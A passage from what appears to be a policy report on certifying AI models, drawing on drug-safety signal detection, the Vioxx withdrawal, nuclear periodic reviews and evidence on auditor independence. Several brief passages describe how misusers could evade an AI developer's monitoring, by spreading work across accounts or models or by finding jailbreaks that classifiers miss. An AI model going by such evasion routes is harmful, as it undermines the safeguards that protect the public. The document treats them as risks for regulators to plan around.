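The reaction appears in 2% of the reports about this medicine and in about 0.2% of the reports about the others, so the PRR is about 9.9. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* counts a signal when the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and two tests suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation. The chi-squared statistic must be at least 4, and here it is about 146. The 95% confidence interval must lie wholly above 1, and here it runs from 6.3 to 15.6. The medicine also has at least three cases, so the reaction counts as a signal.

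The PRR of 9.9 still does not show that the medicine makes the reaction ten times as likely, because the table covers only people who had a problem that somebody reported. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* points out that spontaneous reports contain nothing about people who took the medicine and were fine, so nobody can calculate a risk from them. The PRR would be the same whether 10,000 people took this medicine or 10 million did. The 20 reports would amount to one patient in 500 in the first case and one in 500,000 in the second.

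The ratio also depends on what people choose to report. If a newspaper story prompted 1,000 extra reports of nausea from the same medicine, its PRR for the original reaction would fall by half, to about 5, although the medicine would be no safer. A story about the reaction itself could push the ratio up. The illness being treated may also raise it, since a medicine for liver disease will attract reports of liver failure. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* reports only moderate-to-weak correlations between measures like the PRR and risks estimated in comparative studies. A high PRR is therefore a good reason to investigate a medicine, but is not enough on its own to justify withdrawing it.

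### How fast regulators act

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched drug databases, regulators' websites and textbooks for medicines withdrawn because of suspected harms. For each, they looked up when it was launched, when somebody first reported the harm, and when any country first withdrew it.

| Median interval | All 462 products | Launched after 1960 |
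|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of the harm | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

Harms from newer medicines were reported sooner after launch, which Onakpoya and colleagues attribute largely to better monitoring. Some of this improvement probably comes from the study's cutoff date. The study includes withdrawals only up to 2013, so a medicine launched in 2005 could appear in it only if its problems came to light within about eight years. The cutoff should also have made the time from report to withdrawal look shorter for newer medicines, but that time did not shorten consistently for products launched after 1960. Regulators seem to have improved more at learning about harms than at acting on them.

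Withdrawals were often based on thin evidence. Case reports were the best evidence available before the first withdrawal for 330 of the products (71%), and only 33 (7%) had evidence from a randomised trial or a review of several studies. Countries also disagreed about which products to withdraw. Only 43 products were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country, though some may never have been on sale in many countries.

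The study covers only withdrawn products, so it can't show how many suspected harms turned out to be false alarms or how often a new warning was enough. Downing and colleagues (2017, *JAMA*) instead followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and public safety communications. At least one of these events affected 71 of the medicines (32%), but only three were withdrawn. Among those 71, the first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

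Problems come to light sooner for some medicines. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) examined 52 cancer drugs that received early approval between 2011 and 2020 on preliminary evidence of benefit. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them (69%), after a median of 2.2 years. The 69% isn't directly comparable with Downing's 32%, because it includes ordinary additions to the warnings section of the label. Only six drugs received new boxed warnings, and two were withdrawn for safety reasons. Still, the timing suggests that a product approved on incomplete evidence should be reviewed again within the first two or three years.

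### Vioxx

The best-known failure of this system involved rofecoxib, a painkiller that the drug company Merck sold as Vioxx. The FDA approved it in May 1999. It appealed mainly because it seemed gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. Merck ran a trial called VIGOR to prove this, in which about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older drug, naproxen.

Merck had the results of the VIGOR trial by March 2000. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems, but 20 had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. The paper that announced the results that November left out three of the 20 heart attacks, and the journal's editors later criticised it for this.

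FDA advisers discussed the heart attacks in February 2001. The agency could not then order a label change, so it negotiated with Merck, and a new label describing the VIGOR findings appeared only in April 2002. Merck ran no large trial designed to settle whether Vioxx caused heart attacks. The answer came from APPROVe, a trial of about 2,600 people that compared Vioxx with a placebo to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events affected 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, four and a half years after the first results from VIGOR.

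Jüni and colleagues argued in the *Lancet* that year that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx much earlier. They combined the trials finished by the end of 2000 and found that patients on Vioxx had about 2.3 times as many heart attacks as patients in the comparison groups. Merck disputed the analysis. In 2005, a team led by David Graham of the FDA estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The team multiplied an uncertain risk by the number of prescriptions, so the estimate could be far off, but even a quarter of it would be at least 22,000 extra cases.

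Spontaneous reports could not easily have caught this. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor treating a heart attack had little reason to suspect a painkiller. Reports work best for rare and distinctive reactions. To detect that a product makes a common harm more frequent, somebody has to compare its users with similar people who didn't use it.

Merck also had a plausible innocent explanation for the early signal, and Vioxx stayed on sale while the question remained open. Developers of AI models will also offer plausible explanations, and they will often be right. But the certifier should set a deadline for the test that would settle the matter, and restrict the model if the deadline passes without a result. An expiry date five years after FDA approval would have been a weak substitute, because it would have fallen in May 2004, only four months before Merck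 withdrew the drug.

### The end of routine renewal

The EU has so far required companies to renew a medicine's approval once. Under Article 24 of its medicines directive, an approval is valid for five years. At least nine months before it expires, the company must submit an updated file on quality, safety and efficacy, including suspected adverse reactions and every change since approval. The regulator then weighs the benefits against the risks again. If it renews the approval, the approval normally no longer expires. The regulator can require one more five-year renewal if it has good reason, for example because too few patients have taken the medicine to judge its safety.

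Five years of use often fails to reveal most of what matters about a medicine, although the rule assumes it will. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier American study in which half of all new boxed warnings came more than seven years after a drug's introduction. Onakpoya and colleagues' median of ten years from launch to withdrawal also suggests that five years is often too short.

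An EU reform published in December 2026 makes approvals unlimited in duration from the start. It enters into force on 23 December, according to RAPS's *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026), but Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica* reports that most of it will apply only from December 2028. The five-year rule continues until then. EMA describes routine renewals as an unnecessary administrative burden. Under the negotiated text, the European Commission can still limit a new approval to five years if EMA's scientists have safety concerns.

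Some evidence supports EMA's view that scheduled reviews often find little. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examined 24 studies that companities had to carry out after approval. None of the 22 that measured how well the medicine worked produced results that differed significantly from the original trials. Safety conclusions such as "well tolerated" and "consistent with known profile" recur across the studies. But the studies had no comparison groups, so they would probably have missed a problem like the one with Vioxx.

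The EU is dropping the expiry date for medicine approvals but keeping regular review, as the Commission has proposed for medical devices. Companies must still submit periodic safety reports, most often in the early years, when regulators know least about the medicine. By default, the reports are due every six months for the first two years on the market, yearly for the next two and then every three years.

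The EU keeps short expiry dates for medicines it approves early to meet urgent patient needs. Under the negotiated text, such a conditional approval lasts one year. The company must renew it annually for three years and every two years after that, while it finishes the missing studies. Once it finishes them, the approval can become an ordinary one with no end date.

Conditional approval, like aviation's provisional type certificate, would suit a new frontier model. Moving to an unlimited approval is harder to justify for AI than for medicines. Ten uneventful years are good evidence that a medicine is safe, but they are weaker evidence for an AI model because attackers learn over time, as Heron's developer found in July.

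### Counting AI incidents

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses the American reporting systems for drugs and vaccines, and calls adverse event reporting a critical first step towards judging the costs and benefits of regulation with data. Copying those systems would take a shared database as well as a reporting form, because calculating a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) requires reports on many products that use the same names for the same harms. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that incident reports under the EU AI Act go to different authorities and that nobody has a mandate to combine them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that AI incidents have no standard classification.

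Reported incidents can rise because a system has become more dangerous, because more people are using it, or because people have become more willing to report. Drug regulators know this problem well, and Mengesha and colleagues borrow from epidemiology to address it. Their method estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods, then compares the trends. They call the trend "escalating" if exposure and harm per use are both rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per use is falling. They give no estimate where the evidence is too poor for even a rough one.

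Their example of chatbots and self-harm shows that a raw count can mislead. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news reports, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The matching entries covered two such conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Of the twelve entries for 2025, six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were general accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Most of the increase therefore probably comes from a few broad estimates entering the database, so it is weak evidence about whether chatbots became more dangerous.

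AI developers may be able to monitor ordinary accidents better than drug companies do, because their usage logs record how many tasks a model performs, and drug regulators often lack an equivalent figure. Suppose Heron's users report 30 wrongly deleted files in July, out of 10 million tasks, and 60 in September, out of 40 million. Although complaints doubled, the rate fell from 3 per million tasks to 1.5. A developer could also run a small trial by giving some users the old version and others the new one. Such monitoring works only if users report the errors and an outsider can check the figures.

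Unlike a patient with liver failure, someone who misuses an AI model has a reason to hide it. An attacker can use several accounts, split a job into innocent-looking pieces or divide it between two companies' models. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that no single actor can see every sign of harm. An effective jailbreak could also make the figures look better. If Heron's classifiers flag 500 requests for help with cyberattacks in June and 200 in July, the developer can't tell from the count alone whether attackers lost interest or found a wording that the classifiers miss.

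For the rarest and worst harms, regulators should not wait for incident statistics before reviewing a model. The usual criteria for a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) signal require at least three cases, which could mean three mass-casualty attacks. Even years without an incident would be almost no evidence that a model met a limit as low as the one in Buhl and colleagues' sketch.

Drug regulators already make an exception of this kind. EMA keeps a list of serious reactions that medicines often cause, such as acute liver failure, and its reviewers give reports of them special attention even when the number of reports is not unusual. An equivalent list for AI would also have to include warning signs that come before any harm, such as a working jailbreak for weapons questions or an attack that was stopped in time. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests that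 less severe incidents may precede every serious one. That is plausible for accidents, but a careful attacker may leave no smaller incidents to find.

The same paper proposes labelling each type of harm by its phase, from rare emergence through rapid expansion to an established but uncontrolled problem. A change of phase could prompt a targeted audit or closer supervision. This would suit self-harm linked to chatbots, where there are enough cases to show a trend. A single credible case of a model helping with biological weapons should be enough to start a review.

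## What do nuclear safety reviews and licence renewals add?

An airliner generally keeps the safety standards that applied when its manufacturer sought approval, even if regulators later tighten them for new designs. In many countries, by contrast, the operator of a nuclear power station compares it about every ten years with current standards as well as its original licence, and lists improvements to make. The United States relies instead on constant inspection and a licence that expires. The choice between original and current standards matters for AI because standards for frontier models will probably change much faster than those for reactors.

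### The ten-yearly review

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets out the method in *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013). The operator examines 14 "safety factors", which fall into five groups:

- **The plant:** its design, the condition of its equipment, whether that equipment would work in an accident, and ageing.
- **Safety analysis:** how the plant would cope with a set list of accidents, how likely serious accidents are, and hazards such as floods.
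- **Experience:** the plant's own record, and lessons from other plants and from research.
- **People:** management and safety culture, written procedures, human error, and emergency planning.
- **Surroundings:** the plant's radiological effect on the environment.

The operator and the regulator first agree on which current standards to use. The operator then looks for shortfalls under each factor, considers them together in case several small weaknesses add up to a large one, and proposes improvements with dates. The regulator decides whether the plant can run until the next review.

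Suppose a plant opened in 1985 behind a five-metre flood wall, as its licence required. The wall is still in perfect condition, so an inspector checking the plant against its licence would pass it. But hydrologists now expect floods of up to seven metres. In a periodic review, the operator would have to raise the wall, protect the plant in some other way or justify leaving the wall as it is.

### France's fourth review of its oldest reactors

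French reactor licences have no end date, according to the national regulator, ASN (2021), which has since become ASNR through a merger. Continued operation depends on a review every ten years. The fourth review of the 900-megawatt reactors is especially demanding because their designers had assumed about 40 years of use. The state-owned utility EDF runs 32 of these reactors, which entered service between 1977 and 1988.

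ASN wanted the old reactors to come as close as reasonably possible to the safety of the EPR, the newest French design. The improvements cover fires, floods, earthquakes, the pools that hold spent fuel, and the management of core meltdowns. For example, EDF has to meet a requirement that didn't exist when the reactors were built. It must change the area beneath the reactor so that a molten core would spread out and cool instead of burning through the concrete base.

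The review is slow. ASN's decision cites an EDF planning file from January 2014, but ASN didn't set the conditions for all 32 reactors until February 2021, after a national consultation in 2018 and 2019. According to World Nuclear News' *ASN to extend deadline for upgrades to 900 MWe reactors*, the reactor-by-reactor phase will run until 2031. For a single reactor, ASN's timetable runs from the year before a long shutdown to five years after it. Tricastin 1 was the first of the group to reach this stage and shut down for its review in 2019, so its fifth review will fall due before EDF has finished the fourth for the others.

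A plant can therefore run for years with known shortfalls, but the regulator makes the delay visible. EDF must report publicly every year on its progress and on whether it and its contractors have the capacity to finish on time, according to World Nuclear News' *French regulator approves 50-year operation of 900 MWe reactors*. ASN still had to move some deadlines back. The next group, the 1,300-megawatt reactors, will take until 2040, and EDF reportedly expects to spend €6 billion on extending their lives, according to World Nuclear News' *French regulator says 1300 MW units can operate beyond 40 years*.

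### Why the United States decided against it

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, explains in its *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) that Congress limited reactor licences to 40 years for economic and antitrust reasons, not technical ones. But engineers then based many safety analyses on that figure. The NRC can renew a licence for up to 20 years at a time, with no limit on the number of renewals. By 2025 it had granted first renewals to 97 reactors, and 13 of the 94 reactors then operating had received a second.

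A renewal is much narrower than a periodic review. Besides an environmental assessment, the operator mainly has to show how it will manage ageing in long-lived parts that don't move, such as the reactor vessel and pipes. The NRC leaves pumps, fire protection and flood defences to its everyday oversight because it reasons that a danger such as a weak flood wall should be fixed now rather than at the next renewal.

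This is the best argument against scheduled reviews in any industry. To support it, the NRC points to its extensive inspection programme, which includes inspectors based at each plant and quarterly performance reviews. It also cites a 2010 IAEA mission, which found that American oversight sufficiently met the objectives of periodic reviews but suggested studying other countries' results. NRC staff examined a sample of foreign review summaries and concluded in 2015 that their own system would have detected and corrected the plant-specific problems described there.

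The 2015 study is weak support because the staff were judging their own system from summaries. Detecting a defect is also different from raising a standard. Under the NRC's "backfitting" rule, the agency must normally show that a new requirement would bring a substantial increase in safety that justifies the cost. It can skip the cost test if the plant would otherwise lack adequate protection or fail to comply with existing rules. The American regulator would therefore have to justify raising the five-metre wall, whereas in France the operator would have to justify leaving it as it is.

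The NRC defends backfitting controls on the grounds that they provide order and predictability. This is reasonable for owners who have spent billions on a plant and can't redesign it whenever opinion changes. But even problems that inspectors have found can go unfixed for a long time. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, complained that four of the five NRC commissioners had voted to give reactors until at least 2016 to comply with fire rules.

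Critics have also objected to how early operators can apply for renewal. An operator can apply 20 years before its licence expires, so the NRC may rely on evidence from a plant's second decade when deciding whether the plant can run in its fifth. Campaigners petitioned the NRC to accept applications no more than ten years before expiry, but the NRC refused in 2012.

### Reviews after Fukushima

A scheduled review offers little protection if the most important evidence never leads to a decision. Japan already had ten-yearly reviews before the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident. In 2008, the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres, far above the plant's defences, but did not act on the figure. In February 2011, Japan's regulator approved another ten years of operation for the plant's oldest reactor. On 11 March, a tsunami flooded the plant and cut off its power,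 and three reactor cores melted.

Within two weeks of the Fukushima accident, European leaders called for "stress tests" of every nuclear plant in the EU. The tests covered only three subjects: extreme natural events, loss of power and cooling, and the handling of a severe accident. Operators reported by the end of October 2011 and national regulators by the end of the year. Experts from other countries then checked the reports, finishing in April 2012.

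The tests were unusual because engineers had to work out how much worse conditions could become before the fuel was damaged, as well as whether the plant met its licence. Two plants that both comply can have very different margins if one could survive a flood one metre above its official limit and the other would lose all its pumps at ten centimetres above. In 2014 the EU made ten-yearly reviews compulsory and added joint reviews of a single topic at least every six years.

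In March 2012, the NRC issued three orders requiring equipment and plans for coping with a long loss of power, stronger vents on reactors of the Fukushima type and similar ones, and better gauges in spent-fuel pools. The NRC justified the first two orders as necessary for adequate protection and exempted the third from the backfitting rule, so none of them had to pass the usual cost test. It also required operators to recalculate their earthquake and flood hazards with up-to-date methods.

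That demand counts against the American case for doing without periodic reviews, because there would have been much less to recalculate if everyday oversight had kept the hazard estimates current. In 2011 an NRC task force had recommended that operators confirm these hazards every ten years, but the agency chose to monitor new information itself. In 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 to drop a proposed general requirement to protect emergency equipment against the recalculated hazards, leaving the matter to plant-by-plant decisions.

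### The American reforms since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and speed up licensing. Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)* lists deadlines of nine months for proposed rules and 18 months for final ones. The main change to renewal, proposed in July 2026, would double the maximum extension from 20 years to 40. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, sees this as a path to 100 years of operation.

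The longer extension was still a proposal in August, when Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reported that the NRC expected to publish the final rule in December. The proposal would also cut what operators must put in an application and the records they must keep after approval.

Renewals have already become faster. The NRC finished its review of the Robinson plant in under 12 months, its quickest ever. Hearing rules published in November 2026 generally put challenges to renewals on a track meant for 12-month reviews, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*.

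Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the proposed rule justifies the longer extension on the grounds that most American reactors already operate beyond 40 years under approved ageing programmes. Since renewal concentrates on ageing, holding it half as often would probably not cause the NRC to miss many other problems. But it would make safety depend even more on everyday oversight, and the NRC is losing the people who do it. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the agency had lost its most experienced staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. An AI regulator that replaced expiry dates with continuous monitoring would face the same risk, because a later government could cut the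 monitoring without restoring the dates.

### Should an old model meet today's standard?

The argument for letting old reactors keep old standards is largely that rebuilding them is expensive. It is much weaker for a model that runs on its developer's servers. The developer can put a better classifier in front of it without retraining the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, or move customers to a successor.

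Misuse gives a further reason to be strict because attackers, unlike floods, can seek out the weakest safeguards. If five developers meet this year's standard for resisting jailbreaks and a sixth sells an equally capable model under last year's, attackers will go to the sixth.

Customers have good reason to object to a forced switch, because it would replace a familiar risk with an unfamiliar one. A hospital may have spent six months checking that Heron summarises patient records correctly, and a successor could behave differently, as all four did in Facchini's audit.

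Whether an older model must meet today's rules or those in force at its release should probably depend on the requirement. Every model on sale should meet today's limits on catastrophic misuse. An older model may do so easily, since weak cyber safeguards matter little if the model is no good at hacking. Rules about how developers document training could stay as they were at release, because developers can't go back and create records they didn't keep. If a model fails a current safety limit and better safeguards can't fix it, the regulator could restrict the dangerous uses immediately and give ordinary customers a fixed deadline for switching to another model.

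### A slow method for short-lived models

France took seven years to set conditions for reactors that may run for 50 years or more. Models as short-lived as most of those in Facchini's first audit would be gone long before a review on that timetable finished, and a five-year deadline for improvements would result in none being made.

The French division of labour could still save time. ASN examined the problems common to all 32 reactors once, before turning to each reactor. If a developer uses the same classifier on five models, a certifier could assess it once, then test how it works with each model's tools and settings. The savings would be smaller than in France, because models from the same developer can differ much more than reactors built to a standard design. The certifier could also update its requirements on a separate timetable, so that each review used the latest version without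 anyone writing a standard for that model.

The stress tests are a better guide to how quickly a regulator could act. When a new jailbreak defeats one company's safeguards, a regulator could put the same few questions to every developer and require answers within days. For Heron's October discovery, it could ask whether the researchers' prompts and tools also drew similar weapons help from other models.

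Certifiers could also borrow the idea of measuring margins. Suppose Heron can't complete a dangerous task with 10 million tokens. The claim that it can't do the task has very little margin if Heron succeeds with 20 million, and is stronger if it still fails with 500 million. But the margin would cover only the methods that the testers tried. Engineers can raise the water level in a calculation centimetre by centimetre, whereas a better prompt could let Heron complete the task with fewer tokens than the testers used in January.

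## Do renewal and surveillance audits become a formality?

A renewal date ensures that an audit takes place, but not that it is thorough. Most of the evidence on thoroughness comes from factories, where researchers have compared audit reports with independent measurements and later events. Many of those audits had become a formality, most clearly in a system where factories chose and paid their auditors and nobody checked the results.

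### The three-year cycle

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, sets a three-year audit cycle. The first audit has two stages. Auditors read the company's documents to see whether it is ready, then check whether staff follow the procedures. Smaller surveillance audits follow in the first and second years, and a full renewal audit in the third, before the certificate expires.

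A surveillance audit does not have to cover the whole system. Auditors concentrate on the company's internal audits, complaints, recent changes and progress on earlier failings. The certifier can also visit at short notice to investigate a complaint or a significant change, and it must suspend the certificate if the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements. On paper, the cycle therefore combines expiry, surveillance and event-triggered review. But the company usually picks its own certifier, as Nemati (2019) notes of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard.

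AI companies enter this cycle through ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), which requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, and audit itself. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), covers how competent certifiers must be and how much time they should spend on an audit. Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025. On the usual cycle, the certificate would be due for renewal around the start of 2028. Anthropic has replaced its models several times since the announcement.

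Those replacements need not affect a certificate for processes. King and colleagues point out that management standards do not constrain the quality of what a company produces. ISO 42001, for example, requires a developer to assess risks but does not limit how often a jailbreak may succeed. Heron's developer could therefore keep its certificate while selling a dangerous model, provided it had followed its own procedure for assessing and accepting the danger.

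### Certified on paper

The certificate may be misleading even about processes. Researchers use the term "decoupling" for cases where an organisation keeps its certificate while its daily practice departs from the certified system. Suppose Heron's developer requires two people to approve every change to a classifier after a safety test, but engineers make changes without these approvals and a manager fills them in during the two weeks before each audit. An auditor who reads only the forms will find them complete, but one who also checks the software's change log will notice that the approvals came weeks after the changes.

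Boiral (2007) describes two reasons for adopting ISO 14001 that help explain how such a gap arises. Companies use the standard to manage themselves and to show outsiders that they are legitimate. Better management requires many people to take on new responsibilities in their daily work, but the certificate alone may be enough to impress outsiders. Boiral found a good deal of this ceremonial adoption in the certified Canadian organisations he studied.

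A company's effort seems to matter more than its certificate. Aravind and Christmann (2011), as described by Ferron Vilchez (2016), found that firms that had ISO 14001 certificates but invested little in maintaining and updating their systems did not differ significantly in environmental performance from firms without a certificate. Certified facilities that had implemented the standard well did better than uncertified ones, but certified facilities as a whole did not. The audits had evidently not screened out the weak implementers.

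Other researchers have found real improvements after certification. Potoski and Prakash's *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) concludes that, among more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution, those with ISO 14001 certificates cut their emissions more than those without. In separate work on how long facilities spend out of compliance with government regulations, Potoski and Prakash concluded that joining ISO 14001 improves compliance. Nemati, Zheng and Hu's *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (2016) studied American makers of transport equipment and found a statistically significant reduction in toxic releases among the top 10%.

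There is also evidence in favour of the quality standard ISO 9001. Levine and Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) examined nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Employers that adopted the standard were much less likely to go out of business than similar employers that didn't, and the adopters that survived grew faster in sales, jobs and pay.

These comparisons are all hard to interpret because companies choose whether to seek a certificate. A well-run company can get one with little effort, so certified companies may look better for reasons unrelated to the standard. If an employer pays for ISO 9001 certification because it already expects to grow, its growth could be wrongly credited to the standard. But companies in trouble also seek certificates. In Mexico, plants that environmental regulators had recently fined were more likely to obtain ISO 14001 certification, and regulators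 later fined the certified plants just as often as similar uncertified ones.

Potoski and Prakash adjusted for each facility's past emissions and compliance, and Levine and Toffel matched each adopter with similar companies. These precautions are sensible, but they can't account for a manager's intentions. The favourable findings are still too consistent to dismiss, and they are compatible with Aravind and Christmann's. Certification may well improve companies on average, mainly because some of them take it seriously, but that average doesn't much help a regulator decide whether a particular developer is one that does.

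### An experiment in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) avoided the selection problem by running an experiment, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant normally hires and pays the audit firm.

Gujarat already had several rules against weak audits. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify a firm whose reports were inaccurate.

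The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. In the auditors' reports, 7% of readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit, while independent engineers who measured them at the same plants found that 59% did.

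The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. For two years, about half of them had audits under a different system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits "backchecks".
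- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more honestly under the new one, where they had less to gain from pleasing the plant, so better auditors don't explain the difference.

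The table shows the share of airborne-particle readings that were between 75% and 100% of the limit. An auditor who invents a reading will tend to choose one in this range, because it passes without looking suspiciously good.

| System | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plant hires and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment, central payment and back-checks | 39% | 14% |

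The new system greatly reduced the invented readings but did not end them. It also led the plants to cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, presumably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. Honest reports might have changed little if it had been unwilling to act on them.

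Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one had the largest effect. They think the parts depend on each other. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could offset an auditor's higher pay with a bribe, and back-checks would do little if a reputation for leniency still won an auditor its next contract. They also found some evidence, from outside the randomised comparison, that linking pay to accuracy helped on its own.

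Auditors in Gujarat filed the false reports while the existing rules were in force, including the three-year limit, recertification every two years and the threat of disqualification. An AI scheme that relied on these measures alone would be using rules that failed to prevent false reporting there. In Illinois's annual audits, the developer hires the auditor, as the audited company did under the old Gujarat system. A well-known AI auditor has more reputation to lose than a small testing firm in Surat, but it also has fewer other clients if a developer drops it.

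### Auditors who come back

Even an honest auditor may look less carefully after several visits to the same place. Short, Toffel and Hugill, in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), looked for this effect in 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out all the audits between 2004 and 2009, to check whether suppliers followed buyers' codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. An audit recorded 6.5 violations on average. The table shows how much this number changed with features of the audit, other things being equal.

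| Feature of the audit | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| The factory or its agent paid, not the buyer | 0.6 fewer (8%) |
| The most highly trained team member had taken one more auditing course | 0.14 more |
| The team was all women, compared with all men | 0.35 more |
| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more, which could be chance (p = 0.15) |

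Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself over time, so permanent differences between factories don't explain these results. Unlike the Gujarat researchers, they had no independent measurements, so they know how many violations the auditors recorded but not how many there were.

This makes another result hard to interpret. A factory's second audit recorded about 0.9 fewer violations than its first, and its fourth recorded about 2.8 fewer. The factories may have fixed their problems or learned to hide them. A decline in findings across successive surveillance audits could likewise occur whether the scheme is working or has become a formality.

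The effect of who pays is much smaller here than the effect of the whole package in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A factory that paid for its audit had not necessarily chosen the auditor, whereas the plants in Gujarat both chose and paid their auditors. If so, stopping companies from choosing their auditors matters more than stopping them from paying. But the two studies measure different things, so this is only a guess.

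Familiarity seems to be a problem even when the company neither picks nor pays the inspector. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, studied FDA inspections of medical device factories. Inspection results reliably predicted later recalls, but became unreliable as the investigator gained experience of the site.

*Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a summary by the study's publisher, INFORMS, describes data on 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls over seven years. The risk of a later recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant and 57% higher after the third. The study estimates that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or one in five, for $800,000 in extra travel. If the estimate is right, rotation costs only $8,000 per recall prevented.

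The estimate comes from past records, and the FDA did not choose returning investigators at random. It may have sent the same investigator back to some plants because they were already causing concern, which would make familiarity look more harmful than it is. That possibility less easily explains why inspection results stopped predicting recalls. The evidence for rotation is therefore reasonable, though weaker than the evidence for the Gujarat package.

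### With few auditors and few clients

In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked for the plants in the study. By contrast, frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers and few organisations that can test their models in depth. Brundage and colleagues warn that frontier audits could become "a checkbox exercise", and they want the number of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality. People from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate frontier models themselves, co-wrote the paper, and this overlap suggests that the field is small.

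Suppose there are five developers and four qualified audit firms. A regulator could still assign the firms at random, which would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. But each firm would expect to audit every developer again within a few years. It might also want things from them outside the audit, such as early access to models for its research or well-paid jobs for its staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. These would make the auditors more independent, but they would also keep some of the few qualified people out of jobs where they are needed.

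If no firm could ever audit the same developer twice, annual audits would use up all four firms in four years. But INFORMS reports that a milder rule, under which an investigator never inspects the same plant twice in a row, also eliminated the familiarity problem in the study's analysis, and two firms are enough to follow that rule. A regulator could even keep the same firm and change the people, since the studies of supply chains and medical devices both tracked individual auditors rather than companies.

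However, changing the auditors can mean losing useful experience. Short and colleagues found that more experienced auditors recorded more violations, although the gain shrank with each extra year. A newcomer may also need months to understand how a developer's safeguards fit together. Keeping one person who remembers how last year's version worked might be worth recording 0.3 fewer violations out of 6.5. But the recall figures suggest a greater loss, so a sensible compromise would be to keep one returning member and have someone new lead the audit.

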